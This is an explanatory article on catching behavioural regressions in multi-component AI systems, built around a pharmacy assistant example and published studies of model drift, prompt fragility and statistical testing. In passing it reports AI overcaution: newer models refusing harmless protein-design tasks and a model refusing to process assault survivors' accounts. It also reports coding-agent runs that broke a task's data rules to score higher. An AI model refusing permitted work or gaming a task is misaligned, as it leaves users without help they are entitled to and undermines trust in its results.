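# Catching behavioral regressions when components of an AI system change on different schedules

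## The parts of an AI system and what counts as a regression

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after software changes to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. This is fairly simple for ordinary programs because the same input should give the same output, so a newly failing test points to a fault. It is harder for large language models, which write text by predicting likely continuations, because the same model can give different answers to the same question. A product that uses such a model also has several parts, which different teams or companies update at different times. An update to one part can make the whole product less safe even if that part passed all its own tests.

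A component is a part of an AI system that someone can update separately. A typical assistant has five components: a base model, a system prompt, a retrieval index, a set of tools and a guardrail model.

### One request through a pharmacy's assistant

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on its website. A customer writes that she takes warfarin. She asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain and whether her repeat prescription is ready. Warfarin thins the blood and ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding, so the pharmacy wants a pharmacist to handle the first question.

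The message first goes to the guardrail model, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs and can block or reroute them. The guardrail model lets this message through, and the application adds the system prompt, which contains the pharmacy's standing instructions to answer only from the supplied documents, send questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist, and never advise changing a prescribed dose. The application then searches the retrieval index, a store of leaflets, stock lists and policies, and adds the passages that best match the question.

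All this text goes to the base model, the large language model that writes the reply. Its first output is a request to use a tool, here a lookup in the dispensing system. The application runs the lookup and returns the result. The base model then drafts a reply that gives the prescription's status and refers the ibuprofen question to a pharmacist. The guardrail model screens the draft before the customer sees it.

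| Component | Who usually changes it | Illustrative schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval index | The pharmacy's content staff, through an automatic job | Every night |
| System prompt | The pharmacy's product team | Every week |
| Tool set | The IT department or the supplier of the dispensing software | Every month |
| Guardrail model | A safety team or an outside vendor | Every quarter |
| Base model | The model's vendor | Twice a year |

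The schedule is invented, but the loss of control in its bottom row does happen. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing guide for company AI systems, describes vendors that update hosted models without always publishing a list of changes and retire versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release. Smaller adjustments also count, and the list of possible changes in *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) includes generation settings and the ordinary code around the model.

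A configuration is the exact set of component versions and settings running together at one moment. The pharmacy's schedule includes 435 updates a year, and because the index changes every night, no configuration lasts longer than a day. Between base model changes, the index changes about 180 times and the system prompt 26 times.

### Regression, harmless change and old fault

A regression is a behavior that met a stated requirement before an update and fails it afterwards. The requirement has to be stated first, because almost every update changes some behavior. The pharmacy might require that when a customer on a blood thinner asks about an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen, the assistant refers them to a pharmacist and does not approve the painkiller itself. If a new base model gives the referral in two sentences instead of four, the change is harmless. If the new model approves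 the painkiller and the old one did not, that is a regression. If both approve it, the fault predates the update, and undoing the update will not fix it.

Teams need an earlier result on the same question to tell a regression from an old fault. They therefore keep a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases that they rerun after every change and compare with earlier results. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes such a suite for an assistant in a clinical research platform. It compares versions by checking for breached constraints, such as a new factual error or a weakened refusal, rather than requiring identical text. This works only if each test case describes acceptable behavior. The benchmark in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) pairs each high-risk medical question with an expected safe response, such as a refusal to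 give harmful details or a cautious redirection.

Zhou would rerun the suite after a change to the model, prompt template or retrieval ranking, and after major updates to the documents. This list omits tools and the guardrail model, which account for sixteen of the pharmacy's updates each year, although Zhou elsewhere allows for batch tests after any dependency change. It would be safer for the pharmacy to rerun the suite after tool and guardrail changes too.

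One failing case is weaker evidence of a regression in an AI system than in ordinary software. Muse and colleagues point out that a new version can improve overall and still miss cases that the old one got right, and they recommend judging groups of related cases together. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) treats a newly failing test as a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. A single failure can also happen by chance, which significance tests are designed to account for.

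Rolling back to an old version is also an update, so it can cause regressions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of models that grade search results, found that returning to the predecessor after a successful upgrade can lose substantially more than the upgrade did.

### Safety regressions run in two directions

An update can make a system answer requests that it was right to refuse before. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four commercial models, and later their successors, on the same 726 adversarial prompts. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors and gave harmful answers more often, while the newer Pixtral and Qwen models gave harmful answers less often. Seventeen annotators rated the first round and twelve rated the second, so the change in raters may explain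 part of these differences.

An update can also make a system refuse legitimate requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differ only in how dangerous the target protein is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the harmless versions, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6% of them. Both models refused all of the most dangerous versions, so a regression suite containing only those prompts would have shown no change.

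Refusals of this kind are a safety matter in a pharmacy. A parent whose child has swallowed a second dose of medicine needs an answer or a person to talk to, and a flat refusal provides neither. *CLINIC* (2025), a test of medical language models, therefore includes questions that sound alarming but are medically appropriate, such as how to manage suicidal thoughts in a patient. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) cites earlier work in which health models both complied with harmful requests and refused safe ones. A change in the overall refusal rate therefore cannot be interpreted until someone has sorted the requests by how the assistant should handle them.

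### What an average hides

The table below gives invented results for eight cases from the pharmacy's regression suite. The possible outcomes are that the assistant answers, refuses, escalates to a pharmacist, or acts through a tool.

| Test request | Required | Old version | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday opening hours | Answer | Answered, wrong hours | Answered, right hours | Fail → pass |
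| Delivery of a repeat prescription | Act | Escalated | Acted | Fail → pass |
| Stock of hay-fever tablets | Answer | Refused | Answered | Fail → pass |
| Status of a prescription | Act | Acted | Acted | Pass → pass |
| How to sedate someone secretly | Refuse | Refused | Refused | Pass → pass |
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | Escalate | Escalated | Answered "yes" | Pass → fail |
| Meaning of an overdose warning | Answer | Answered | Refused | Pass → fail |
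| Highest daily dose of paracetamol | Answer | Answered, right figure | Answered, twice the right figure | Pass → fail |

Both versions pass five of the eight cases, so the average doesn't show that the new one is better at shop business and worse at medicines.

Each of the last three rows is a negative flip, a single test case that passed before an update and fails after it. The term comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied it to language tasks, where flips appeared after even very small changes in training. Published rates are not always comparable, because papers divide by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides the negative flips by all test cases, which gives three in eight here, or 37.5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and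 Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives three in five, or 60%.

Real updates show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu tested successive versions of small open models on 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but Llama 3.1 missed 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. Roughly 260 others must therefore have gone from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, even though Qwen 3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly.

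Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since flips on this exam clustered where the old model had been unsure. On school mathematics problems, which Qwen 2.5 mostly solved, only 31 of 1,196 correct answers became wrong. But luck does not explain all the losses. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked both Llama versions 2,000 exam questions ten times each to separate lasting changes from chance. The average rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of the questions reliably improving and 10.3% reliably getting worse. Llama 3.1 improved in law, economics and psychology and got worse in physics. A pharmacy should worry about losses concentrated in one subject, because medicines may be only a small share of what its customers ask, and a loss there might barely change the average.

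### A simple measure of drift

Scoring every reply against a requirement takes work. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed systems, propose a cheaper first check. Take a fixed set of *n* test requests, run them through the old and the new version, and count the number *k* whose outcome type differs. The outcome drift is

D = k / n

In the pharmacy's table, four of the eight requests change type, so D is 0.5. Calculating D requires only a label for what the assistant did with each request, not an answer key.

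A value of D above zero is only a reason to investigate. Of the four changed outcomes in the table, two are improvements and two are regressions. D also gives a question about hay-fever tablets the same weight as one about warfarin. It doesn't count the doubled dose of paracetamol, perhaps the most dangerous row in the table, because the assistant answered both times. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest also scoring the content of the answers. If outcomes vary from run to run, D can exceed zero even when a version is compared with itself.

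### Why a result belongs to a configuration

The pharmacy's table doesn't show which component caused the flips. The new refusal could come from the guardrail model or the base model, and the wrong dose could come from a bad document in the index. The cause may also be a combination of components. Badagi and colleagues describe a retrieval component that returns accurate documents and a model that writes sound prose, but together they produce an invented answer. An interaction is an effect that appears only when particular versions of two or more components run together.

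The same caution applies to published results about "a model". Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which could equally well come from a filter or from the model itself. They therefore attribute the refusals to the whole access path, meaning the model plus any instructions and filters the vendor adds. In a smaller trial with three models from other vendors, changing only the system prompt shifted refusal rates by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points.

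Test settings can also affect whether a model appears to have regressed. On questions from the same exam, Sheng and Lu recorded a small loss from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, while Cacioli recorded a small gain. They drew different samples of questions. Sheng and Lu also took the single most probable answer from each model, whereas Cacioli sampled ten answers from compressed copies of the models. Either difference could explain the opposite results. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) studies how results depend on test settings and records whether each model got each question right under 26 different test configurations.

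A result for one configuration is therefore weak evidence about the next. Badagi and colleagues advise changing one thing at a time, first running the new model with the old prompts and then introducing the new prompts. In the pharmacy, that means testing against a frozen copy of the index, because otherwise the nightly rebuild changes a second component during any test that lasts more than a day. An old and a new version of each of the five components make 32 possible configurations. Testers who cannot run them all can use covering arrays, which are short lists of configurations that include every combination of versions for any small group of components.

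To compare two results at all, a team needs a record of what it tested. For the pharmacy's assistant the record should contain:

- the dated version of the base model, the endpoint (the network address at which the vendor serves it), and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies;
- the full text of the system prompt;
- a snapshot of the index and the search settings;
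- the version and description of every tool;
- the guardrail model's version, policy text and blocking thresholds;
- the version of the application code that connects these parts;
- the date, the version of the regression suite, and the version and instructions of whatever grades the replies.

Published evaluations already keep parts of such a record. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tests the software that turns models into agents, lists the versions of that software, the temperature, and the limits on text and turns. *AgentS4D* (2026) asks anyone who repeats its safety tests to also identify the versions of the test cases and analysis code. In *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), a test of agents that build climate models, each system reached through an intermediary uses one fixed provider with no fallback, so a busy server cannot cause a silent switch to another provider. Its released data include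 checksums, which are short codes that change when the file they are computed from changes.

The grader belongs in the record because it can regress too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge model marked the case unsafe, then marked it safe after the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the same policy. If a team rewrites its grading instructions between two runs, a regression may therefore appear in the results or disappear from them even though the assistant hasn't changed.

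The base model's entry is the least reliable. The pharmacy can compute a checksum for its prompt and its index, but not for a model that runs on a vendor's servers, because it doesn't have the model's files. It can request a dated version instead of the newest one, which is called version pinning. Even then, it records only the vendor's name for the model and has to trust that the name still refers to the same model.

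## GPT-4 in 2023: a model that changed behind the same name

OpenAI released its GPT-4 language model in March 2023 and was running a new version by June. Both were called GPT-4, and outsiders had little information about what had changed. Many users were convinced that the model had become worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured the difference. They could do this because OpenAI still offered both versions as snapshots, dated copies that developers can request separately.

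The researchers gave the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1, which keeps random variation low. The first version of their paper covered four tasks, and a later revision covered eight. The table shows revised results for three of them.

| Task and measure | Questions | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
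|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers: correct answers | 1,000 | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Programming: code works exactly as delivered | 50 | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Programming: code works once other text is removed | 50 | 52% → 70% | 46% → 48% |
| Sensitive questions: direct answers | 100 | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Sensitive questions inside a jailbreak: direct answers | 100 | 78% → 31% | 100% → 96% |

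The number questions took the form "Is 17077 a prime number?", with an instruction to think step by step before answering yes or no. Of the 1,000 numbers, 500 were prime and 500 were composite. In March GPT-4 wrote out its working, and its replies averaged 638 characters. In June it skipped the working and replied in about four characters, almost always with "[No]". It judged 499 of the composites correctly but only 12 of the primes.

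Without the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Most of the March version's advantage therefore came from writing out its steps, which the June version no longer did.

### Changed behavior and lost ability

Many readers took the first paper as proof that GPT-4 had declined. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, objected that the results showed a change in behavior but gave no evidence of lost capability. They define capability as what a model can do with the right prompt, and behavior as what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire their capabilities in pretraining, which takes months, and vendors do not repeat it for their largest models. Fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that vendors carry out regularly, brings out some capabilities and suppresses others. Two versions released three months apart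 should therefore have much the same capabilities, even if they respond differently to the same prompt.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main criticism was that all 500 numbers in the first paper's primality test were prime. A model that always answers "yes" would score 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "no" would score zero, without either doing any arithmetic. When they ran the models on 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that all the models were guessing and were equally bad at the task.

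The revised results don't fully support that conclusion. After Chen and colleagues added 500 composites of their own, a model that called every number prime would have scored 50%, but the March version scored 84%. The results probably differ because the two teams chose different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with factors below 30, so that a model could not take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than nine in ten of those have a factor below 30. The March version could apparently recognize easy composites but not hard ones. On this test, the June version mainly lost the tendency to write out its working when asked.

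The programming test had a similar flaw. The first paper checked only whether the model's reply ran as a program exactly as delivered. By June, GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which made the code easier to read in a chat window but stopped it from running. Its score fell from 26 of 50 in March to 5 in June. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the test penalized this helpful formatting and never checked whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and tested again, the number of working programs rose from 26 in March to 35 in June, so GPT-4 had become better at these problems.

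In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to tell in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

### What a product loses when only behavior changes

The objection matters less to someone who has built a product on the old behavior. Software that ran GPT-4's replies directly as code would have worked on about half of these problems in March and a tenth of them in June, because the formatting marks kept the June code from running, even though the code itself was better. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point, noting that a changed model can break software already in use and that it is little comfort to users that the ability still exists under a different prompt.

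A formatting change can also become a safety regression. Suppose the pharmacy's application first prompts the model to answer, with yes or no in square brackets, whether a message mentions a blood thinner. If the answer is "[yes]", the application sends the message to a pharmacist. Chen and colleagues tested this kind of instruction, and GPT-4 followed it 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% of the time in June, because it had started to capitalize the answer. An application that looks for the exact lower-case text would miss the model's correct answer, and the question about warfarin and ibuprofen would not reach a pharmacist.

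A model update can also make existing software work better. One of the eight tasks used LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. LangChain required replies in a fixed format, which GPT-4 often failed to follow in March. GPT-4's answers matched the reference answers on 1.2% of the questions in March and 37.8% in June. A developer who had written a workaround for the March version would then have had to check whether the workaround still helped.

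To test safety, Chen and colleagues wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly and labeled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June. It also became better at resisting a jailbreak, a story that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5 went from 2 answers to 8, though a difference that small could be chance. GPT-4's replies on this task also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals, which a pharmacy might count as a loss.

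GPT-4's accuracy on US medical licensing exam questions fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. It must therefore have gone from a right answer to a wrong one (a negative flip) on between about 4% and 8% of the questions.

### Why a prompt may fit only one version

Developers spend much of their effort on prompts, and a model update can undo that work. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied this with toxicity detection, which means deciding whether a text is abusive. They used five GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI had released between March 2022 and September 2023, and treated each of the ten pairs of an older and a newer model as a possible update. They tested four prompts on 1,000 public comments, 41 of them toxic, and 174 GitHub discussions, 74 of them toxic.

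Accuracy fell in 47 of the 80 combinations of update, prompt and text set (58.8%), and in 33 of those 47 it fell by more than 5%. The same update can help one prompt and hurt another. These figures can't be used to estimate how often real updates do damage, because the ten updates share five models and a single weak model affects four of them. The table gives accuracy on the public comments for three of the models.

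| Prompt | text-davinci-003 (Nov 2022) | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 (June 2023) | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (Sept 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction before the text | 86.2% | 67.1% | 68.8% |
| Short instruction after the text | 81.4% | 74.5% | 51.8% |
| Detailed description of toxicity | 93.8% | 92.8% | 73.3% |
| Short instruction with two examples | 93.3% | 77.4% | 82.0% |

On the June 2023 model, the detailed description beat the other three prompts by a wide margin, so a team that compared them would have chosen it. On the September model that prompt lost almost 20 points, and the prompt with two examples became the best of the four. Many developers also had to move from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI was about to shut down the older model. After that move, all four prompts became less accurate on the public comments, although three became more accurate on the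 GitHub discussions.

Accuracy is a poor measure for the public comments because only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would score 95.9%, better than any result in the table. The accuracy scores therefore depend mostly on how rarely a model flags harmless comments. Ma and colleagues report similar results for F1, which counts both false alarms and missed toxic comments.

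The way developers tune prompts helps to explain the losses. They try several wordings on one model and keep the one that works best. That wording suits both the task and the model's tendencies, such as how much weight it gives to instructions that come last. A new version may have different tendencies, so the same prompt may work less well on it. Ma and colleagues advise teams to keep their old prompts, because an earlier wording may work better on the new version than the current wording does.

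They also found that 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong in an update. As in Sheng and Lu's exam results, the models' confidence tended to be lower on the cases that flipped. Even so, 63.8% of the regressions involved texts that the model labeled the same way in all twenty repeated runs. A regression suite of only borderline cases would have missed many of these regressions.

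On the GitHub discussions, 90% of the regressions involved toxic text, which made up only 42.5% of the set. A moderation tool that relied on the new version would have let these misclassified toxic discussions through. Severe cases made up 54.1% of the toxic discussions but 66.7% of the regressions among them.

### Pinned names, floating names and retirement

In 2023, developers could request GPT-3.5 by a floating name, gpt-3.5-turbo, or by a name pinned to the June snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. OpenAI could point the floating name at a newer version at any time. It had changed the model behind that name twice by November 2023, and nothing in the developers' own software showed the change. Pinning lets a team run the old and new versions side by side and choose when to switch.

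It only postpones the switch, however, because vendors retire old versions to free computing capacity for new ones. OpenAI had already scheduled 2024 shutdowns for four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. The table gives the main terms in the 2026 versions of OpenAI's deprecation policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's model pages.

| Vendor | Minimum notice | Requests to a retired version |
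|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialized variants, possibly two weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fail with an error message |
| Google (Gemini API) | Two weeks for previews and for a change behind a "latest" name | Some go to a newer model |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal compliance. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5, which shuts down on December 11, 2026, but only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from October 14, 2026 to January 14, 2027, although both are general-purpose models. An older edition of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* policy set a six-month minimum. The minimum is now 60 days, which is exactly the notice Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 4.5 when it told developers on November 23, 2026 that the model would retire on January 22,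 2027.

In those 60 days the pharmacy would have to run the regression suite on the replacement model with its index and prompt unchanged and, if necessary, revise the prompt and run the suite again. OpenAI and Anthropic advise customers to test a replacement on their own tasks before the old model is retired.

A model's name alone does not show whether its version is pinned. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, every Claude model name refers to a fixed snapshot, including the undated names Anthropic has used since Claude 4.6. For earlier models, Anthropic also offers short names that point to the newest dated snapshot. Retirement notices can be confusing too. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer with a product in daily use asked whether retiring a dated version of GPT-5 mini would also retire the undated name. OpenAI lists both for shutdown on the same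 day.

### A dated version that led to a newer one

Even a model name that includes a date does not always keep pointing to the same model. In spring 2025, developers could use a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro whose name ended in 03-25, for March 25. On May 6, Google released a newer preview, 05-06. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, announced that the March name now pointed to the May version, "so no action is required to use the improved model". Google later redirected the May name to the general release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, as confirmed in a reply to *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* on its forum.

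Developers objected in a long forum thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, and several complained that they had received no warning. One posted the data returned with a reply, which showed that the application had asked for the March version but the version field contained the May one. Some participants defended Google, saying it had always described previews as subject to change. Their critics accepted this but argued that a date is pointless unless it identifies a fixed version. One developer would have preferred the endpoint to go offline, because an outage is obvious at once, whereas a changed model can take hours to diagnose.

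A participant in the same thread compared outputs at temperature zero and found that the redirect did not apply on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, where the March name still returned the March model. Two products could therefore have requested the same dated version on the same day and received different models, so the pharmacy's record needs to include the endpoint.

One complaint, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, came from a developer of an app that turned sexual assault survivors' accounts into structured reports for the police, lawyers or therapists. The developer wrote that the May version of the model refused to engage with these accounts even with every adjustable filter off. This is one person's account and includes no test results, but the regression it describes is plausible.

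Google has since redirected requests for versions that it classed as stable. On its model pages, it recommends stable versions for most products, says that they "usually don't change", and gives gemini-3.5-flash as the example. According to its changelog, on October 8, 2026, Google began routing requests for that model to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been on general release for eight weeks, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The changelog has no earlier notice of either change, though Google also keeps a separate page for retirements. On Vertex AI, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically fails with an error, according to Google's *model versions*.

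For the pharmacy, an error would be safer than a redirect. If the application received an error, it could send every question about medicines to a pharmacist until the problem was fixed. After a redirect, the assistant would keep answering in an untested configuration. The pharmacy can reduce this risk by logging the version field returned with each reply and rerunning the regression suite whenever that field changes. This works only for changes the vendor reports, so detecting unreported changes requires monitoring the endpoint from outside.

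Vendors withdraw settings as well as models. To limit random variation, Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 and Ma and colleagues set it to zero. Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects any request that sets a temperature, and Google deprecated the same setting in July. A team that moves to Anthropic's new interface can no longer repeat an old test at its original temperature, and it has to compare versions whose answers may vary between runs.

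## Telling a regression from random variation

Suppose the pharmacy runs its regression suite on Monday and again on Tuesday without updating anything. A few cases will probably pass on one day and fail on the other. If a new base model arrives on Wednesday and several more cases fail, the team has to decide whether the failures come from the update or from the same variation it saw on Tuesday.

### Why identical runs differ

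A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different token early on can change the rest of the answer. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token instead of choosing at random.

Answers can still vary because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which its chips add numbers. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the vendor's server is. In an experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in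 LLM Inference*, an open Qwen model answered the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter mainly when more than one token has a substantial probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Models that write out long chains of reasoning have more chances to diverge. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. On a 30-question mathematics contest, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation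 of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. The standard deviation was below 2 points for the two models that did not reason at length. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic removed the variation on this test.

Vendors can fix the batch problem, but the model then runs more slowly. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order of addition independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers to its prompt about Feynman were identical, and a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. The method in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) also gives identical results on different types of chip. The pharmacy cannot install either fix on a vendor's servers.

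Graders also add variation. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts that received more than one label in five runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
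| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Some of these changes came from the judge. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave the same reply all five times to 154 of the prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 89.1% of the replies that both labeled. Results were least stable for requests for copyrighted text and hardly varied for the 15 prompts about self-harm.

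### How much an unchanged system varies

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for an AI agent to fix. Automated tests check the fixes, without a judge model. The researchers combined three models, two agent programs and two temperatures into twelve setups and ran each one ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One setup with the Qwen3-32B model scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A team that happened to get the best of those runs before an update and the worst after it would have seen a five-point drop that the update didn't cause.

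Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, and it lowered one model's repair rate from 31.4% of the faults at temperature 1.0 to 20.4% with the same agent program. If the pharmacy tests at zero to reduce noise but serves customers at 1.0, it is testing a configuration that no customer uses.

Averaging several runs is safer but takes a lot of compute. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites the earlier study's estimate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and a 1-point gain about 36. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

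An average can also hide unreliable results on individual cases. One setup that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of its tasks in an average run, but only 15.5% consistently across five attempts. For a safety requirement, the lower figure is closer to what a pharmacy needs, because many customers will ask the same question about warfarin and each of them needs the referral.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested coding agents on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. Runs of the same pairing typically varied more than the six averages differed. With three runs each, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. At that rate, a team that tried an agent three times would have about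 a 91% chance of seeing no violation.

### Comparing the same cases before and after

A regression suite has an advantage over two unrelated samples, because both versions answer the same cases. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use this in a test based on one that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Suppose the pharmacy's suite has 1,000 cases and an update raises the number of failures from 20 to 30:

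| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 966 | 14 | 980 |
| Old version fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The 982 cases with the same result both times carry no information about which version is better. The other 18 consist of 14 new failures (negative flips) and 4 repairs. If the new version is no worse than the old one, a changed case is at least as likely to be a repair as a new failure. The team can therefore ask how often 18 tosses of a fair coin would give 14 or more heads. With *b* new failures and *c* repairs, the exact one-sided McNemar test calculates

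p = P(X ≥ b), where X ~ Binomial(b + c, ½)

In the example this is

p = [C(18,14) + C(18,15) + C(18,16) + C(18,17) + C(18,18)] / 2¹⁸ = 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.015

where C(18,14) is the number of ways to choose 14 cases out of 18. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this bad if the two versions are equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so this one counts as evidence of a regression.

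A test that treats the two runs as independent samples uses only the totals, 20 failures in 1,000 and 30 in 1,000, and gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is not significant. The two tests give different results because they assume different amounts of chance variation. With independent samples, the difference between the failure counts has a standard deviation of about 7, so ten extra failures are only 1.4 standard deviations from zero. With the same cases, the standard deviation is the square root of 18, or about 4.2, so ten extra failures are 2.4 standard deviations from zero. The independent calculation includes the chance that one version was given harder cases, which cannot happen when both are given the same ones.

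*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The pharmacy has to keep the result of every case, not just the totals, to use the paired test. A rise from 20 failures to 30 could come from ten new failures and no repairs, which gives a p-value of 0.001, or from 30 new failures and 20 repairs, which gives 0.10.

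Counting repeated runs as separate results can overstate the evidence for a regression. If the team ran every case ten times and counted 140 new failures and 40 repairs, the p-value would be tiny, even though ten near-identical runs contain little more information than one. Kübler and colleagues instead average each case's score over its runs. They then randomly swap the old and new scores within each case many times and count how often the shuffled data show a loss as large as the real one.

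### What the test detects

Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, applied the test to compressed models, which store or process numbers with fewer bits to save money. Most of their models answered 25,282 questions from six benchmarks, so the team needed a way to combine six results. They used three:

- The pooled test adds up the new failures and the repairs from all benchmarks and runs one McNemar test. It is best at finding a small loss spread over everything.
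- The max drop test calculates (b − c) / √(b + c) for each benchmark, takes the largest value, and compares it with the largest values in simulations where nothing got worse. It is best at finding a loss confined to one benchmark.
- Fisher's method calculates a p-value pᵢ for each of *T* benchmarks and compares −2 Σ ln pᵢ with a chi-squared distribution with 2*T* degrees of freedom. Its sensitivity lies between that of the other two.

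They flagged a model if any of the three p-values fell below 0.05. The table gives some of the results and uses the paper's labels for the types of compression. KV-FP8 compresses the data the model stores about the text so far, and the others compress its weights and, in some cases, its calculations.

| Model | Change | New failures | Repairs | Loss of accuracy (points) | Pooled p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
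| Llama 3.1 8B | None (rerun) | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FP8 | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | w8a16 | 577 | 549 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
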